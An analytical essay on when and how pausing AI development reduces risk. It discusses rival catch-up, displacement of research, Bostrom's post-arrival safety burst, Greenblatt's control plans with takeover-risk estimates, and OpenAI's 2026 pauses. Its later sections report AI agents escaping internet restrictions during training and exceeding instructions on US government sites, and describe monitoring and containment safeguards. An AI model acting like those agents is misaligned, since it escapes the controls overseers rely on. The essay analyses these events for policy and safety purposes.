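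A long period with few small accidents may mean that people have made the system safer, or that they are suppressing all but the worst accidents. If a few very large events cause a growing share of the damage, as with American wildfires, that suggests the second explanation.

Some dangers hardly grow during a delay. In the two years that New Zealand kept its borders closed, the number of people who could catch COVID-19 stayed about the same, and vaccines then made most of them much less likely to die. A more dangerous variant could have raised the risk, but the delay itself didn't put more people in danger. By contrast, if the computing power available for AI keeps doubling every six months, it quadruples every year relative to a fixed limit, and lifting that limit gradually takes longer the later it begins.

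## When delay moves the risk to someone else

A company that pauses AI development delays only its own work. If a rival can build the same system, the danger arrives as soon as either company builds it, so the world's delay may be much shorter than the pause.

### The first-arrival rule

Suppose a leading company is about to build a dangerous AI capability but pauses for 12 months, while a rival is 5 months behind. The capability then arrives 5 months late, in the rival's hands. If the leader pauses for D months and is g months ahead, the world's delay is

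min(D, g),

the smaller of the two numbers. For a joint pause, g is the leader's head start over the nearest developer outside the agreement. Suppose developers A, B, C and D would reach the capability in months 0, 5, 9 and 20:

| Who pauses | First to arrive | World's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A, for 4 months | A | 4 months |
| A, for 12 months | B | 5 months |
| A and B, for 12 months | C | 9 months |
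| A, B and C, for 12 months | A | 12 months |

Developer D doesn't have to join the last agreement, since A finishes eight months before D could. A two-year pause would also need D, and probably others, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling.

The rule applies to dangers that one developer can cause alone, such as losing control of a superintelligent system. But the harm from criminal hacking grows with the number of people who have the tools for it, so one company's restraint can still reduce that harm after a rival has caught up.

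### Where the risk goes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a pause may drive work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. But work that moves abroad may go to a company that takes more care than the one that paused, and the least careful rival may be in the same country.

Criminals and terrorists can also look for the least restrictive AI system in either the United States or China, which Kyle Chan calls "safety arbitrage" in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. If only American models refuse dangerous requests, these users can switch to Chinese ones, so Chan proposes common guidelines for both countries.

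Bostrom also warns that if a pause exempts national security, work could move from civilian companies to military projects, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

An agreement can also push work into secret programmes. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear weapons easier to control. This is less true of the biggest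 AI data centres, which use as much electricity as a city.

### Trading one danger for another

A delay can also leave people exposed to a danger that the delayed technology would have reduced. Something similar happened when Germany closed eight reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident and burned more coal than it otherwise would have. The closures lowered the risk of a rare accident but increased air pollution, which kills people every year.

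Suppose a technology adds a yearly risk a and lowers other yearly risks by b. As long as the risks are small, delaying it by D years changes the cumulative risk by

(b − a) · D,

so the delay helps only if a is larger than b. If an AI system would add 0.3 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year but cut the risk of an engineered pandemic from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, a five-year delay avoids 1.5 points of one danger and keeps 2 points of the other.

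Many people in AI believe b is large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Bostrom adds that more advanced AI might help to stop misuse of the AI the world already has, so a pause would leave the world exposed to that misuse for longer.

Only reductions that people can't get another way should count towards b. If a narrow program for designing vaccines would provide most of the protection against pandemics, governments could allow it and still delay more general systems. Bostrom's argument about existing AI is also weaker if each new generation of AI brings dangers of its own.

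### Stem-cell research after 2001

The best measurements of displacement come from stem cell research, where the objection was ethical. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. Most of the old lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine. The policy didn't restrict private or state money.

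Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened to American research. They counted how many later papers cited 16 important early papers on these cells each year, separating the citing papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States. Other countries were catching up in science generally, so the American share might have fallen even without the policy. To allow for this, they did the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field took off at about the same time, also with a breakthrough in the United States, and the policy didn't affect it.

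American stem-cell output was 51 percent lower in 2001 and 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, relative to research abroad and to the trend in RNA interference. The gap averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The policy itself can't explain most of the drop in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues think the uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. The top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while other institutions still had not by 2007. Private money helps explain the recovery at the top universities. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept this research physically separate from federally funded work. The number of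 papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect on American output. Of the 1,847 papers published up to 2010, 34 percent were American, the same share as in RNA interference. The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years, so even a severe early drop hardly changes the total for the decade.

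Vakili and colleagues found that the work moved. Within the United States, it became concentrated in states that paid for it themselves, especially California. Almost 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors, and Americans worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with strict ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5.

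Countries with strict rules produced 11 percent of the stem-cell papers, compared with 25 percent of those on RNA interference. Countries with flexible rules produced 54 percent of the stem-cell papers and 37 percent of those on RNA interference. Strict rules therefore seem to have held back stem-cell research where they applied, though the countries that had them may also have had less public support for the research.

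Rivals may even have sped up. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews by Dominique McMahon in China, India and Brazil, where several people said American reluctance made the field a good one to enter. The first-arrival rule assumes that rivals keep working at their usual speed, so it can overstate the delay when a leader's absence attracts new competitors. Neither study shows how much later any particular discovery came, and the effects of a modest funding limit are weak evidence of what a strictly enforced ban would do.

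The withholding of Mythos Preview in 2026 gives a rough measure of the head start g for AI. Open-weight models took about three months to catch up on the simulated network attack but much longer on writing exploits, so g differs between the two capabilities. Withholding the model for a year would have delayed wide access to the network attack capability by about three months at most, and to exploit writing by longer.

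### The argument over pausing alone

The main objection to a unilateral pause is that it would let someone worse take the lead. The American government has treated AI as a contest for some time, and in July 2025 President Trump spoke at a summit called "Winning the AI Race". In January 2026, Semafor reported Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

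Amodei still thought that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but by September he had become convinced, and wrote, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the usual objection a few days later.

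Amodei opposes an American pause without China. He would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but said "we should try".

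One reply is that followers copy leaders, so they slow down when the leader does. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Suppose a leader stops 6 months short of a dangerous capability, with a rival 5 months behind. At its usual speed, the rival reaches the capability 11 months after the leader stops, which is 5 months later than the leader would have. If the rival works at half speed once it has nobody to copy, it needs 5 months to reach the point where the leader stopped and another 12 to reach the capability. That is 17 months in total, so the leader's stop delays the capability by 11 months.

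This reply is convincing only if the leader stops well short of the danger. A leader that stops one month short has already shown its rival how to get nearly all the way there, so the delay is only 6 months. Nobody has measured how much slower the followers would be without a leader, and the stem-cell interviews are a reason to doubt that all of them would slow down.

Supporters of a pause also hope that one side's restraint will prompt an agreement. A treaty did follow within three years of Nixon's 1969 decision, but the Soviet Union cheated on it. The quick response to Amodei's essay shows that American companies can at least agree in public. Agreeing on what to do is harder. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin writes that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

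*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, attributed the calls to a wish to keep market dominance. It pointed out that the same companies were adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. Some of this criticism is fair, and a pause that hurt their own business would be more persuasive than an essay. Bostrom also warns that pushing for a pause can intensify competition by drawing governments' attention to the technology's importance.

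The most practical reply is that a leader can pause for part of its lead without losing first place. A company that is 5 months ahead can pause for 4 and still arrive first, though it will then have only a month left for any later problem. But it is hard to know how large the lead is. If it is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9 months, a two-month pause always keeps first place, a five-month pause loses it one time in three, and an eight-month pause loses it two times in three. A secret project would make the true lead smaller than it looks.

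Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January and wants other companies to follow, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If an American rival is less than six weeks behind, Anthropic's postponement alone delays the arrival of equally capable models by less than six weeks. But if all the American companies did the same, they would probably keep their lead over Chinese developers, since the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were still months behind on cyber tests.

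Amodei's preferred plan would widen the democracies' lead over China. AsiaOne reports that he considers a global slowdown more realistic than a formal pause. Democracies would slow their own AI development while using export controls and better security to hold China back. China would limit its own AI because the technology could threaten Communist Party rule. If the controls add six months to the lead, the democracies can safely pause for six months longer. But the controls also give China more reason to see the slowdown as a plan to keep it behind, which makes a joint pause harder to negotiate.

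Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models might not lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it isn't obvious that any government would still control it.

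### When moving a risk is still a gain

How much a leader should fear losing first place depends on how careful the rival is. Let p₁ be the chance that the leader's launch ends in catastrophe if it goes ahead now, and p₂ the chance for the rival at today's level of safety research. If the rival arrives first, and safety research during the delay cuts its risk by a share s, the world is safer when

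p₂ · (1 − s) < p₁.

If the leader's risk is 10 percent and the rival's is 15, the delay is worthwhile only if research cuts the rival's risk by more than a third. If the rival's risk is 50 percent, research has to cut it by more than four fifths, which is unlikely within 5 months. If the rival is more careful than the leader, the delay is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything.

These risks differ because developers make different choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says that much depends on how a company trains its models and whether it will hold one back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A leader that pauses can therefore still reduce the risk by publishing its safety research, as long as the rival uses it. But outsiders should compare the developers' risks, because each one has an interest in believing it is the careful one.

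Moving a risk can also help if it endangers fewer people or animals. In 1954 the US government began studying foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs, on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Britain studied the virus on the mainland at Pirbright, where it escaped in 2007 and infected nearby farms. The water around an island separates the virus from most livestock, though it doesn't make an escape from the lab less likely. Moving a superintelligence wouldn't help in this way if it could harm people everywhere.

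Finally, moving a danger can make it easier or harder to detect. A country that can't buy the best chips may need more chips and more electricity to train the same model, which makes its data centres easier to find. A ban on large training runs makes detection harder if developers respond by spreading the work over many small sites. An inspector might then prefer that the danger arrive slightly earlier in a known building than later without warning.

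## When in a technology's development a delay is worth most

What researchers can achieve in a six-month pause depends on when it comes. Years before a dangerous system exists, they have to guess what it will look like. Once it exists, they can test it directly, but by then rivals may be close behind and the danger may already have begun.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks when an hour of work does the most to reduce a distant risk. Research on a specific danger usually does more good when the danger is closer, because distant dangers are hard to predict. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later find that another kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as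 it would be later.

Other work does more good early. The sooner training and changes of direction happen, the longer their benefits last, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, so it can't all wait until the last year. Ord was least sure about this last point, since business examples suggest that a couple of years is enough.

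He recommended concentrating on direction, training and growth for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so the same argument now favours direct research on risks from AI.

Ord doesn't discuss delays, but we can extend his argument to them. Suppose that 100 people work on the safety of a technology this year, that their number grows by 20 percent a year, and that the dangerous system arrives after five years. In the fifth year they can study something close to the finished system, which makes an hour of work worth ten earlier hours. Measured in early researcher-years, the total is:

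| One-year delay | Total work | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,610 | |
| At the beginning | 3,230 | 620 |
| In the final stage | 5,100 | 2,490 |

The late delay adds four times as much work because it gives researchers a second year with the nearly finished system. The early delay still helps because more people are available by the time the system is nearly finished. If the field stopped growing during the early delay, that delay would add only 100.

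A delay is hard to time well without knowing how far away the danger is. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world. A pause that looks early may therefore be late.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

Most of the models discussed earlier assume that safety improves at a constant rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a rate that changes over time. Before the system exists, progress is moderate because researchers have only weaker systems and general theories to work on. Once it exists, they can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects a burst of very fast progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

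In one version, the launch risk falls by 5 percent a year before the system exists. If it is 50 percent when the system arrives, it then falls like this:

| Time after the system arrives | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end | Points removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% | 4.2 |
| Next year | 25% | 26% | 0.7 |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Next ten years | 2% | 17% | 0.03 |

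One month of work right after the system arrives lowers the risk about as much as two years of work beforehand. About the same number of people die of other causes during a month's delay at either stage, so Bostrom would rather delay at the stage when a month of work lowers the risk most.

He then calculates the best pause after the system arrives. The figures below count only people alive today and assume a 3 percent discount rate, mild risk aversion and a life twice as good after a successful launch. The risk in each column is the risk of launching today, and safety work lowers it in the years before the system exists.

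| Years until the system exists | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | Launch at once | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points where Bostrom assumes progress slows down. The results therefore mostly reflect his guesses about how long the burst lasts, and nobody has measured such a burst. The pauses get shorter if the new AI makes the world deadlier, for instance by helping people make weapons. If the death rate doubles when the AI arrives, the best pause in the top row for a 20 percent risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

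### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until people can build the system, then being ready to slow down before launching it fully. He thinks it is hard to change when people will be able to build it, because that depends on technical difficulty and competition, whereas company leaders or governments may be able to choose to pause before the full launch.

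If people could also speed up the earlier work, his model often favours doing so. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. The best plan is then to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, with a risk of about 10.5 percent by his formulas. If the system instead arrives on schedule and people pause for 9.4 months, the risk is 9.4 percent, but the launch comes four and a half years later. If a launch today would carry an 80 percent risk, the model no longer favours hurrying.

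The advice to go slowly at the end assumes only that safety work goes faster once the system exists. The advice to hurry before then also depends on counting mainly the people alive today. For someone whose priority is preventing human extinction, an extra percentage point of extinction risk is far worse than a few years of waiting, unless other dangers are very large.

The model may also understate the harm of hurrying. It assumes that the burst cuts the risk by the same share even if people have skipped all five years of preparation. If people would have used those years to train the researchers and build the tools that the burst depends on, as Ord's argument suggests, hurrying would also weaken the burst.

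### How much time political will can provide

The best pause is useful only if somebody can arrange it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes what AI safety researchers could do with different amounts of political support:

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
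| C | A leading company that uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | Almost none |

Greenblatt also describes a plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 percent under plan A to 75 percent under plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time, because a world that could agree on plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too.

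Under plan C, a company with a lead of at least four months could use all of Bostrom's 3.6-month burst, but a rival would catch up if it paused for 1.3 years. Greenblatt expects the company to hand over work to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way. He recommends that people put most of their effort into plans C and D.

Recent politics supports that priority. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Planning for the shorter periods has begun. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what a responsible company should do under plan C, though the original roadmap comes with a warning that it is a very rough draft.

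### The case for stopping early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop AI development long before a dangerous system exists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

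Some people think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, in which case even a good late pause isn't enough. If the launch risk is 99 percent when the system arrives, the burst of safety progress Bostrom assumes would lower it only to 52 percent after 1.3 years and 40 percent after 6.3 years.

An early halt also makes sense for people who are less pessimistic but doubt that anyone would recognise the right moment for a late one. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5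 November, almost four months after 15 July, a gap slightly longer than the whole 3.6-month burst in Bostrom's model.

Late pauses are also the hardest to enforce. A company close to a very valuable system has the most to lose by stopping, and its rivals may be only months behind. Once a model is finished, someone can also steal it and run it elsewhere.

But an early halt has to last much longer, and inspections have to become more intrusive the longer it lasts. It would also keep researchers from studying the systems they could learn the most from. One compromise is to agree in advance on a trigger for the halt, as in the safety frameworks described earlier, but set it well short of the danger. If evaluators need four months to notice that a model has reached the trigger, the trigger should be at least four months of progress away from anything catastrophic.

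### Pausing too early

Bostrom worries that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Even an ignored call for a pause can do harm, because if no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave the warning.

In his phased model, this worry is serious. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent and there is a 50 percent chance that people will agree to pause for the 3.6 months after the system arrives. That late pause would remove 15 percentage points of risk, while a pause of the same length before the system exists would remove less than one. If the early pause lowers the chance of the late one from 50 percent to below about 46 percent, it does more harm than good.

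An early pause could also make a later one more likely, for instance by giving inspectors practice and showing that rivals keep their word. There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. OpenAI paused in 2026 and then paused again within weeks, which is mildly encouraging. But a company that pauses after something has gone wrong doesn't have to persuade anyone that the problem is real.

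### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved its own models, and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

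OpenAI had also stopped some other research immediately after the break-in. It then began to isolate programs that run AI-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet and test these barriers with simulated attacks. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't tell within another 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

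These changes were unfinished when the company announced them on 18 August, and much of the work with Astra and the largest planned training run were still on hold. About a month later, an AI agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training and testing of its most capable models from late September until 1 October. Condon also reports that the company had just disclosed incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

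In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further safeguards, including training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

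OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that companies should have to document their safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write safety cases, structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation. The company admits it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as aviation's.

These pauses are fairly good evidence that pausing for a few weeks late in development can produce useful engineering. The company learned from the break-in and the later escape which barriers were too weak, and it probably couldn't have found the same gaps by pausing two years earlier. But the first pause didn't prevent the second incident, and outsiders have no measure of how much either pause lowered the risk.

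Better containment doesn't make a model trustworthy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Since Anthropic carried on, OpenAI's pauses probably did little to delay the most capable AI worldwide.

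### When AI speeds up AI research

A month of delay also holds back more progress than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

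The figure is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

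Whether faster research calls for longer pauses depends on how much it speeds up safety work. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous system is 12 months away and the safety work it requires also takes 12 months. If AI progress is now a times as fast and safety work b times as fast, the safety work finishes after the system arrives by

12/b − 12/a

months, which is the pause needed before launch:

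| Speed of AI progress | Safety work at the old pace | Safety work 1.5 times as fast | Safety work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 months | None | None |
| 1.4 times | 3.4 months | None | None |
| 2 times | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 2.9 times | 7.9 months | 3.9 months | 1.9 months |

METR's estimate covers AI progress but not safety work. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and parts of safety research don't have clear answers, so b may be smaller than a. Security engineering should benefit more, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon.

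A pause can also slow safety work if it takes away the AI models that help with it. In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and also stopped them from using tools. It had handled this better in August, when it moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

Faster progress also leaves less time to act. If a rival is six months behind and both companies then double their speed, the gap shrinks to three months. That gap is too short for even the 3.6-month burst in Bostrom's model, unless the burst speeds up as well.

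Governments don't automatically act faster when AI research speeds up. If AI progress doubled in speed, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of development at the old pace. Officials who want to be able to call a pause late in development therefore have to start preparing earlier.
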